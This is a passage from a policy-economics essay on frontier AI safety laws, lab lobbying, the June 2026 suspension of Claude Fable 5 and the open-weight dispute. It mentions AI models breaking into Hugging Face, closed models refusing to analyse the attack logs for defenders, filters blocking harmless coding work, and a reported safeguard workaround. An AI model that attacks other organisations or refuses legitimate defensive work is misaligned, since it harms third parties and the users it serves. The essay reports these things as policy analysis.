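Critics can reply that an exemption may not last. California's legislature said in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that it may then need to pass another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. An investor deciding whether to fund a new lab might well expect the threshold to be lowered before the lab makes a profit. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would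 have to pass a new law to cover smaller developers.

The federal bill also covers some start-ups that the state laws do not. A lab with $20 million a year in revenue that spends $400 million a year of its investors' money on AI would be far below the states' $500 million revenue line. But over three years it would take in $60 million in revenue and spend $1.2 billion, which would make it a large developer under the federal bill.

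A $10 million compliance cost would be half of this lab's revenue but only 2.5 percent of its spending. Spending is the better comparison for a young lab because revenue covers little of it. Investors who provide $400 million a year would be unlikely to leave over another $10 million, so the federal bill is less of a barrier than it appears from revenue alone. The main obstacle to competing with a frontier lab is the cost of training a model.

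### The squeeze just above the line

Developers that have just crossed a threshold have the best grounds for complaint. A developer that keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit earns $50 million on revenue of $500 million and owes nothing under the state laws. One more dollar of revenue brings the $10 million cost, which takes a fifth of its profit. Its revenue would have to reach $600 million before it earned $50 million again.

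A company with steady sales might choose to stay below the $500 million revenue threshold. A lab trying to catch OpenAI probably wouldn't, because it would have to give up that goal. If it was growing fast, it would bear a heavier burden than the leaders for only a year or two. Its burden could also depend on how the states divide their administrative costs among large developers. An equal split would take a much larger share of revenue from a company with $600 million in revenue than from one with $20 billion.

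The federal bill's top tier puts extra duties on the leaders, which offsets some of their cost advantage over smaller developers, but those duties would have to be very expensive to remove it. If a developer with just over $500 million in revenue pays 2 percent of it, or about $10 million, to comply, a leader with $20 billion would have to pay $400 million to bear the same share. The leader's verification organisation would need to cost $390 million a year more than the smaller company's audit, which is hard to imagine unless the verifiers' findings delay the leader's products.

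Weak penalties could also ease the burden on the companies in the middle. California's maximum of $1 million for a violation is a tenth of the hypothetical compliance cost, so a developer could find it cheaper to break one duty than to meet them all, though it would risk its reputation and could face several penalties at once. Still, a leader can't profit much from a rule that its rivals can cheaply ignore. The federal bill would be much more expensive to ignore, because a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

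### Would the leader come out ahead?

A leading lab with $20 billion in revenue could recover $10 million by raising prices 0.05 percent, if sales stayed the same. For Claude Fable 5, priced at $50 per million output tokens, that would add 2.5 cents per million.

But the law has to cause that rise in prices, and the state laws have few ways to do so. Exempt developers have no reason to reduce output. Developers just above the threshold have higher costs, but the added costs mostly don't depend on how much they sell. A company that has already paid its auditor still earns money on each extra customer, so it has little reason to turn customers away. Prices would rise only if the fixed cost drove some developers out of the market or kept others from entering. A fixed cost of 2 percent of revenue might drive out a company that was already failing.

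Business customers that found a leading lab too expensive could also switch to an open-weight model, whose developer may be in China and hard for an American state to fine. These substitutes limit how much any lab can charge, even if a safety law weakens its closest American competitors.

The argument that regulation protects leading labs from competition is therefore a weak objection to the current state laws. The leaders have a small advantage over companies just past the threshold, but there is little sign that it would let them raise prices by more than the law costs them. The argument was stronger against SB 1047, which had no revenue test and would have interfered more with how developers worked.

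### Why licensing would be different

Under a licensing rule, unlike a transparency law, the largest cost usually comes from waiting for permission. If a review takes six months, an established lab can keep selling its licensed model, while a newcomer has to pay its researchers and rent chips with nothing to sell. At $40 million a month, the newcomer would spend $240 million before its first sale, 24 times the hypothetical cost of a transparency law. The price of the application is minor by comparison. If the licensing rule applied to any sufficiently capable model regardless of its developer's revenue, it could also remove the exempt competitors who keep prices down.

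The established lab would lose money too. If its next model would have brought in an extra $2 billion a year, a six-month delay costs it $1 billion. The lab gains overall only if the licence keeps away competition that would have cost it more than that. This is more likely when its existing model is well ahead of everyone else's, and less likely when a rival already has permission to sell a better one.

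The filing rules in New York, Illinois and the federal bill are closer to company registration than to drug approval. They are a little like licensing in that a large developer can't legally operate without a current filing, but the filing contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about whether a model is safe.

Another power in the federal bill is more like a licence. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless renewed on a fresh finding. Developers could still release a model without prior approval, but it could be suspended afterwards. This power would apply to frontier developers of any size, though those with the most capable models have the most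 reason to fear it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its best model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version.

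The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the danger, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it complied by shutting both models off for everyone.

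The legal basis was export control. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models. None of the frontier safety laws was involved. New York's law had not taken effect, the governor of Illinois had not yet signed his state's law, and SB 53 contains no power to halt a release.

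Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business sells access to Anthropic's models, triggered the export controls by reporting a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full hacking ability of the more advanced model, and that the Trump administration accused Anthropic of recklessness.

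Anthropic disputed this, saying the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but it named the models it tested, which makes its claim easier to check than an accusation of recklessness.

On 26 June, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and customers of the big clouds regained access soon after. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts the suspension as 19 days, up to the return of access.

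Anthropic gave no figure for the revenue it lost. In an invented example, a model that earns $5 billion a year would lose about $260 million in sales over 19 days. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, and if half of that spending stayed with the company, the loss would be $130 million, or 13 times the invented annual cost of a transparency law. Only one lab would bear this loss, while its competitors could keep selling their models.

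Anthropic bore other burdens as well. It trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often and passes the blocked requests to an older model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that some users complained of worse performance within days of the model's return. The filter would be an understandable reason for the complaints, but the paper doesn't establish that it was the cause.

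Anthropic also agreed to give officials early access to important new models, assign its own staff to help test them, and set aside computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says Anthropic made the security commitments in exchange for an end to the licence requirement. A smaller lab with a less capable model would have had much less reason to make such promises.

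The episode may also give leading labs a reason to want a federal law. In its first statement, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to state the basis for an order and the conditions for ending it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A lab that expects more orders like the one in June could gain from such a law, even if it would prefer that government had no power over releases.

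The protection may not be complete, though. The bill's procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but a future administration might argue that its concern about foreign users was a different kind of risk and use export controls again.

### Voluntary caution and legal duties

A lab can also hold back a product or add safeguards without being ordered to, and counting the costs of those choices as costs of SB 53 or the June order would overstate how expensive the rules were. Anthropic chose to give Mythos 5 only to selected partners. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards, and it set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It also decided to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, which it said had "real costs for us with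 customers".

Anthropic's June promises are harder to classify, but they are closer to a settlement than to a voluntary pause. No statute required them, but Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's best model off the market. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the Commerce Secretary lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

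California, New York and Illinois also make a lab's own promises enforceable, since all three allow penalties against a large developer that breaks its published framework. A lab that promises in its framework to withhold any model above a certain level of danger, and then releases one, can be fined. It may change the framework first, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A competitor that never made the promise can release a similar model without breaking its framework, so the laws give a careful lab some reason to promise less in writing.

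## What the labs' lobbying shows about their interests

Outsiders can rarely see what a rule would cost a lab, so they often look at the lab's lobbying instead and reason that any bill it backs must be good for it. President Trump used a version of this reasoning to dismiss the labs' warnings in September 2026, after the heads of several labs called for slower AI development. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them "if strongly implemented", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The words "if strongly implemented" are important because an executive who expects weak enforcement can safely ask for a strong law.

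### Why support doesn't prove a gain

A lab has reason to back a bill in public if

Δp × (V(rule) − V(alternative) + B) + G > 0

Δp is how much the lab's support raises the chance that the bill passes. V is the value of the firm, as before. B is what the lab's managers would pay for the protection the rule gives the public, and G is the goodwill the lab earns by supporting the bill, minus the cost of lobbying.

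People who infer that a lab gains from a rule it supports usually mean that the lab is worth more with the rule than with no rule. But a lab may back a rule that costs it money, to avoid a worse one or because its managers believe in it. Goodwill can also be reason enough if the lab's support hardly affects the outcome.

Suppose a rule would cost a lab $20 million, its managers don't care about the public benefit, and supporting the rule would earn $3 million of goodwill. If the lab's support raises the chance of passage by 5 percentage points, it adds $1 million to the lab's expected costs, so the lab comes out $2 million ahead. If its support raises the chance by 50 points, the added expected cost is $10 million, and the lab would do better to keep quiet or fight. The same lab could therefore back a bill that was sure to pass and oppose an identical one that was close. Once a governor has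 signed a bill, the lab's support can't affect its passage and mostly shows that the lab wants goodwill or hopes other legislatures will copy the law.

The formula also assumes that a lab lobbies the same way in public and in private. Trade associations make that hard to check. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were each lobbying against SB 1047 or belonged to groups that were. It cautioned that a member doesn't necessarily share all of its group's positions. But membership lets a company keep a moderate tone while the group asks for a veto. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Newsom for one and called the bill's checks on cloud customers "industry-killing".

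A company's letters can be incomplete too. The Markup (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about SB 1047 that hardly mentioned its protections for whistleblowers. The companies may have had no objection to those protections, or they may not have wanted to be seen objecting.

### The positions, 2024 to 2026

The table lists positions that the companies took in letters and public statements, or that a California legislative committee recorded.

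| Bill | Company | Date | Position | Stage of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Google | summer 2024 | oppose unless amended | before the last major amendments |
| SB 1047 | Meta | summer 2024 | "concerns" | before the last major amendments |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | 23 July 2024 | support only if amended | before the last major amendments |
| SB 1047 | OpenAI | 21 August 2024 | oppose | after amendment |
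| SB 1047 | Anthropic | 21 August 2024 | benefits "likely outweigh" costs | after amendment |
| SB 1047 | xAI (Elon Musk) | August 2024 | California should probably pass it | after amendment |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | 11 August 2025 | wants another way to comply; doesn't name the bill | before passage |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | 8 September 2025 | support | before passage |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | 21 August 2026 | support, and make it stricter | after signature |
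| RAISE Act and SB 315 | OpenAI | 9 September 2026 | says it "has supported" both | after signature |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | OpenAI | 9 September 2026 | support | passed, not yet signed |
| FRONTIER Act | OpenAI | September 2026 | supports independent audits, not the whole bill | in Congress |

The California bill SB 813 would let the state designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another, AB 1405, would set standards for AI auditors.

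The later rows cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the table doesn't show what Google, Meta or xAI wanted from the later bills. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, as did OpenAI's Sam Altman. Their agreement is a weaker signal than backing a bill, and slowing down may not hurt them. If every lab slows down together, none loses customers to a competitor with a newer model, and all can spend less on training.

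SB 1047 is the strongest counterexample to the claim that safety laws are a plot by the leading labs. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, calling it an attempt by the market leaders to build a moat. But when Transformer reported on that campaign, no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill, and IBM opposed it. The two investors also owned stakes in OpenAI, one of the market leaders that, by their argument, the bill would have protected.

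Meta objected partly because of the bill's effect on open models. Its executive Rob Sherman told Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also warned that the bill could make California a bad place to develop AI, ThePrint reported. You would expect these complaints from a company that thought it would lose from the bill, but they don't prove that Meta would have lost, since a company can exaggerate its costs to get a milder bill.

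### Anthropic's amendments

Lawmakers can see a lab's interests more clearly in the changes it requests than in its stated support or opposition. Yandle similarly said that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than about its aim.

In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It wanted to keep the requirement for a written safety plan but let each developer decide the plan's contents. Under its proposal, the state could act before harm occurred only in limited cases, such as when a developer failed to follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic also wanted to drop the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

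All of these changes would have made the bill cheaper for both Anthropic and its competitors, so they seem an unlikely request from a company trying to raise its rivals' costs. Other requests helped companies elsewhere in the supply chain. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the requirement that cloud providers check their customers, arguing that it duplicated federal requirements. It also asked them to remove the rules on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, which it said had nothing to do with catastrophes.

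One of Anthropic's proposals would have increased the labs' exposure to liability. A developer would have shared liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that an AI developer, unlike a laptop manufacturer, can train its product to refuse to help with an attack.

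That proposal can support opposite conclusions about Anthropic. A lab that fears a catastrophe would want every developer to have a reason to prevent one. But the rule could also give an advantage to a lab that already has a good safety plan, because that lab would bear less of the new liability than a careless competitor.

Legislators accepted many of the changes, eliminating the Frontier Model Division and narrowing the state's power to act before harm. They rejected many others, keeping the customer checks and the short reporting deadline. In its second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the result as halfway between the original bill and its own version. It now thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it wasn't certain and never used the word "support" to describe its position.

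This was more than Anthropic had promised. In July, it had said it might not support the bill if legislators made only some of the changes. In its August letter, Anthropic called the compliance burden feasible for "companies like ours" and said the bill would largely exempt smaller developers. It also complained that some companies had no safety plan and others had been vague about theirs. A requirement to publish a plan would burden those companies more than Anthropic, which already had one.

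A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. The company said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier labs already followed, and would create a level playing field by stopping competition from pushing labs to disclose less (Anthropic, 2025). SB 53 also gave developers 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024.

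Anthropic wanted some parts of SB 53 to go further. It worried that the computing threshold would miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. These changes would probably have raised Anthropic's costs, though a lab that already publishes detailed test results would pay less than most to comply.

Amodei was aware of the accusation that safety rules protect large labs. He told KQED that Anthropic didn't want "to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition", and he praised SB 53 for treating large and small companies differently. A lab has a reason to say this even if it isn't true, but an exemption written into law protects small developers regardless of why a lab asked for it.

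### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on the same day that Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI (2024) argued in its letter to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they were a matter of national security. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. It listed federal measures it supported, including congressional backing for the US AI Safety Institute and money for research and training. As the letter described them, none of those measures would have placed a safety duty on OpenAI.

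Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of his bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That makes the letter hard to use as evidence of what the bill would have cost OpenAI, because it doesn't identify which duties worried the company. A company that objects only to a state imposing the rules could welcome the same rules from Congress, or could be counting on Congress to do nothing.

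The next year, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), made a more specific proposal, asking Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed a similar framework elsewhere. Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency would count. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to federal testing of its models, so it could have met California's requirements at almost no extra cost. A competitor that had done neither would have had to sign one of these agreements or follow the state's rules in full.

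In the same letter, OpenAI asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily bear. The letter therefore fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI wanted to burden start-ups, and its main effect would have been to save OpenAI money.

In 2024, OpenAI warned against a patchwork of state laws, but its tone changed a great deal in 2026. In early June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework based on what the state laws had in common. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted that the blueprint came out a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described the state laws as the groundwork for a national standard and called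 this "reverse federalism".

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face triggered no disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in development. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor those models for attempts to get past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

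Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before it became law. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed duties could create a moat, because newer developers would have to pay for more safety staff and monitoring. He added that the protections might also be necessary. Kimura's company sells systems for controlling AI, so it might gain customers from the rule he was criticising.

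SB 53 spares most of the smaller companies Kimura had in mind, so a developer just above its revenue threshold is more likely to be hurt. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of computing power. Once OpenAI had paid for the engineering, a law requiring the same safeguards would raise its costs less than those of a lab that had not started.

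But the computing part of the cost continues, and it grows with the amount of training a lab does. A monitoring rule is therefore less like the fixed $10 million in the earlier example, and would cost more for the labs that train the most.

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) tied the call to OpenAI's concern that AI could speed up its own development. OpenAI's announcement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), asked Congress to require testing, independent assessments, incident reports and better cybersecurity. It also asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* described these as requirements OpenAI wanted for itself and its competitors.

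Lehane wanted the rules to cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and leave out start-ups. He also said that frontier rules shouldn't become a way to restrict open-weight models. If Congress followed this advice, OpenAI's cheapest competitors would avoid the costs of the rules and would still limit what OpenAI could charge.

He wrote that OpenAI had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but he gave no dates and didn't mention that OpenAI had at one point lobbied against SB 53. He was more open about the four California bills that OpenAI endorsed that day, including SB 813 and AB 1405. He said OpenAI had reconsidered some bills it had previously declined to endorse because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

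All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI could affect only Newsom's decision to sign them. Its support for the FRONTIER Act's audits came earlier in the legislative process and could make more difference. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for a third party to assess developers' work. OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill.

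OpenAI backed the independent review of safeguards, one of the more expensive requirements in the bill. The review applies only to developers in the bill's top tier, which are companies of roughly OpenAI's size. OpenAI's support is therefore hard to explain as an attack on small competitors, though the requirement could still hurt a large competitor that had spent less on safety.

### Election money

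A political donation is usually better evidence of how much a company or its executives care than a letter, which costs almost nothing. Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections goes through super PACs and related non-profits. Super PACs are committees that can spend as much as they like on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours a single national AI framework over separate state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own committees for state races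 and had committed about $65 million by early 2026.

The general election is on 3 November 2026, so there are no final spending totals yet, and these early commitments shouldn't be read as amounts spent. The donors' choice of targets is better evidence of what they want than the election results will be.

The donation from Brockman, OpenAI's president, was personal, and the company may disagree with how the group spends it. OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, but Brockman helped fund a campaign against the law's sponsor. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI accepted the New York law only because Congress hadn't passed a federal one. Andreessen Horowitz's money is harder to interpret as evidence of a frontier lab's interests, because the firm invests in many smaller AI companies as well as OpenAI.

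Anthropic's $20 million is twice the hypothetical annual compliance cost used earlier. The spending shows that the company wanted stronger rules enough to put money into supporting them, but not whether it expected to recover the money through higher prices.

### Three explanations

Critics usually explain the labs' support for safety rules as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. If that is right, a leading lab should back rules that are cheap for it and expensive for competitors, and resist exemptions for the competitors that threaten it. A lab may instead be sincerely concerned about safety, in which case it should back effective rules even when they cost it money, and want stricter ones when it sees new evidence of danger. A lab might also be settling for a mild rule to avoid a strict one. In that case it should oppose even mild rules while a strict one looks unlikely, then support the mildest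 serious proposal once a strict one becomes more likely.

A desire to raise rivals' costs explains little of the labs' lobbying on SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the bill, and Anthropic asked for changes that would have made compliance cheaper for everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for small developers to be exempt, which would defeat the purpose if those were the rivals they had in mind. The explanation fits better if the rivals are other frontier labs. Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI asked for more monitoring, and each measure would have required the lab's closest competitors to do something it was already doing.

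Sincere concern explains Anthropic's liability proposal and its wish for a stricter SB 53 well. It can also explain OpenAI's change of mind, since OpenAI's own models had just attacked another company. But the attack also gave OpenAI more need of goodwill and legislators more reason to pass a harsh law, so self-interest could explain the change too.

Some harsh proposals were already public when OpenAI called for mandatory rules on 9 September. In July, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing superintelligent AI. A ban would hurt OpenAI far more than an audit, and the federal FRONTIER Act would also block new state duties on catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A lab that expected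 a ban or tougher state laws could therefore benefit from the act. But if OpenAI only wanted to avoid those, it is surprising that it endorsed the audits before the rest of the bill.

If a lab supports mild rules only to avoid strict ones, it should have lost interest in mild rules after Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, the strictest bill then close to becoming law. OpenAI lobbied against the milder SB 53 in 2025, which fits this explanation, but Anthropic endorsed the bill. This is only a rough test, because the threat of strict rules remained after the veto and the two labs may have judged that threat differently. Still, it suggests that fear of a stricter law explains OpenAI's record up to 2025 better than it explains Anthropic's.

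OpenAI's motives in 2026 are much less clear. All three explanations predict that a lab in its position would ask for mandatory rules on frontier developers. The goodwill in the earlier formula could by itself explain OpenAI's support for laws that had already been signed.

### What would tell them apart

Since the explanations overlap so much, more endorsements of popular bills won't help us choose between them. It would be more useful to watch how a lab responds when a bill changes in a way that affects the lab's profits and the public's safety differently.

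| Change | Lab raising rivals' costs | Sincerely concerned lab | Lab avoiding a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance becomes cheaper for competitors, with no loss of safety | objects | approves | has no strong view |
| Stricter proposals all fail | still backs the rule | still backs the rule | stops backing it |
| The lab itself gets an extra duty that makes its models safer | objects | accepts | objects |

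A real lab probably has mixed motives, and its managers may disagree with each other, so it may not match any column exactly. A lab could also accept an extra duty in order to look sincere, if it valued the goodwill enough, so its behaviour after the publicity fades would be more informative than its first response.

Internal documents would be even better evidence. A lab's estimate of what a bill would cost it and its competitors could show whether it expected to gain. Its instructions to trade associations would show whether it was privately opposing a bill it praised in public. Congressional investigators and courts can sometimes force companies to hand over such records.

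Share prices are less useful here than for many other regulations. In principle, investors' response to news about a bill shows how they expect it to affect a company's profits. But Alphabet, Google's parent, is so large that a compliance cost of $10 million a year would be undetectable in the ordinary daily movements of its shares. A rule that could delay or stop the release of a major model would be more likely to have a noticeable effect on the share price.

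## Closed labs against open-weight developers

A limit on open-weight models could be worth far more to a leading lab than any advantage from disclosure rules, because it would remove competing models that anyone can download for free. It would also cost other parts of the industry money, including some of the labs' own suppliers and investors. In July 2026, the release of a capable Chinese open-weight model led more than 270 companies and organisations to take a public position on such limits.

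### Substitutes and complements

An open-weight model is a substitute for a closed one, because a customer who runs it no longer needs to buy access from a lab. It is also a complement to chips, cloud computing and the work of fitting a model into a product, because the downloaded file is useless without them.

Suppose customers can buy only a closed model, at $1 a task. The lab spends $0.40 of this on computing power and keeps $0.60. Somebody then publishes an equally good model that needs the same computing power, and hosting companies offer it for $0.50 a task, of which $0.40 covers computing and $0.10 covers hosting and integration. The lab cuts its price to $0.80 and keeps the customers who trust it most.

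| | Closed model only | With a free open model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks run on the closed model | 100m | 50m |
| Tasks run on the open model | none | 110m |
| Lab's income after computing costs | $60m | $20m |
| Computing firms' revenue | $40m | $64m |
| Hosts' and integrators' revenue | none | $11m |
| Customers' total spending | $100m | $95m |

Banning the open model would reverse the changes in this invented example. The lab would gain $40 million, computing firms would lose $24 million, and hosts and integrators would lose $11 million. Customers would pay slightly more for far fewer tasks.

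Computing firms gain from the open model only if it doesn't save too much computing power. If it needed a quarter as much, they would earn $11 million from its 110 million tasks, at $0.10 each, and $20 million from the lab. The total of $31 million is less than the $40 million they started with. Customers would have to run 200 million tasks on the open model for computing firms to earn $40 million again.

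Demand has grown enough to help nearly everyone. Taboga estimates that weekly use on the OpenRouter platform rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent to 23 percent, but use of those models still grew nearly fortyfold. Nvidia's quarterly revenue almost doubled, from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion in the spring of 2026. These figures don't show how much the closed labs would have sold without open competitors, so we can't use them to estimate how much a limit on open models would be worth to those labs.

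Many customers keep paying for closed models when a cheaper open one is nearly as good. In mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens on OpenRouter, compared with $0.23 for open ones, and still handled about 80 percent of the tokens. Taboga explains that the weights are only one part of the service customers buy. The service also includes software tools, search, enough machines to respond quickly, and a supplier that a bank or hospital can hold liable. Economists call these complementary assets. Even so, some customers switch to open models. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

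### Safety duties after release

Some safety duties only make sense if the developer still controls its model.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a dangerous model | The developer switches off its service | The developer can stop distributing it but can't delete other people's copies |
| Watch for misuse | The developer can check requests and close accounts | The developer sees only the customers of its own hosted version |
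| Keep safeguards in place | The developer can add or update filters at any time | Anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards |

Anthropic could obey the government's order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because it ran the model itself. Moonshot could not have obeyed a similar order against a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. That July, one federal bill proposed a duty to maintain a way to shut a system down. An open-weight developer could not meet that duty unless the law excluded copies outside its control.

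The size thresholds in the state laws don't solve this problem, because even developers with high revenue can't recall weights that have been downloaded. A recall duty therefore amounts to a ban on publishing weights.

The security argument for such duties starts from the same facts. If a closed lab discovers that its model can help people make biological weapons, it can block those requests and investigate the accounts that sent them. An open-weight developer that discovers this a week after release can do almost nothing, so it has to judge the risk correctly before release. A single mistake could permanently give that ability to anyone who wants it.

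Dario Amodei gave biology as his main example in Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. Even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccine production, faced that kind of delay. If attackers have such a large advantage, giving both sides the same model makes the world more dangerous. The argument applies only to models with dangerous abilities, and Amodei called the others "a public good".

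Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need powerful models too, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, closed commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Hugging Face used open models on its own machines instead. The incident is good evidence that overcautious filters can hurt a defender, but weaker evidence against limits on open weights, because a closed lab could give trusted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

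The charge that safety rules suppress competition is older than this dispute. In a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote that the "true purpose" of AI regulation was to suppress open-source work and deter start-ups. It argued that large companies could praise open models in public because they expected the rules to apply only once an open model became a competitive threat. It compared this with Microsoft's past warnings about the security of Linux, a free competitor to Windows.

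Both sides can be right about the same rule, because an open model good enough to be dangerous is probably also good enough to take customers from the best closed models. A rule aimed at the danger will therefore usually protect the leading labs as well. A rule that restricted open models even after they had passed the same safety tests as closed ones would be a better sign of suppression than the benefit to those labs.

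### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights on 27 July. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported the company's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), but came third behind them on the broader index that Taboga used. Running that index's tests cost 57 percent less with K3 than with Fable 5 and 29 percent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 was less than half as fast as either.

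SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that on 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. Distilling a model means training another one on its outputs. The practice is common and often legitimate, but American officials said Moonshot had done it covertly and on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which would bar Americans from accessing a company's models without a licence.

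Moonshot had said that K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The Chinese government also rejected the accusation. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a spokesperson pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases.

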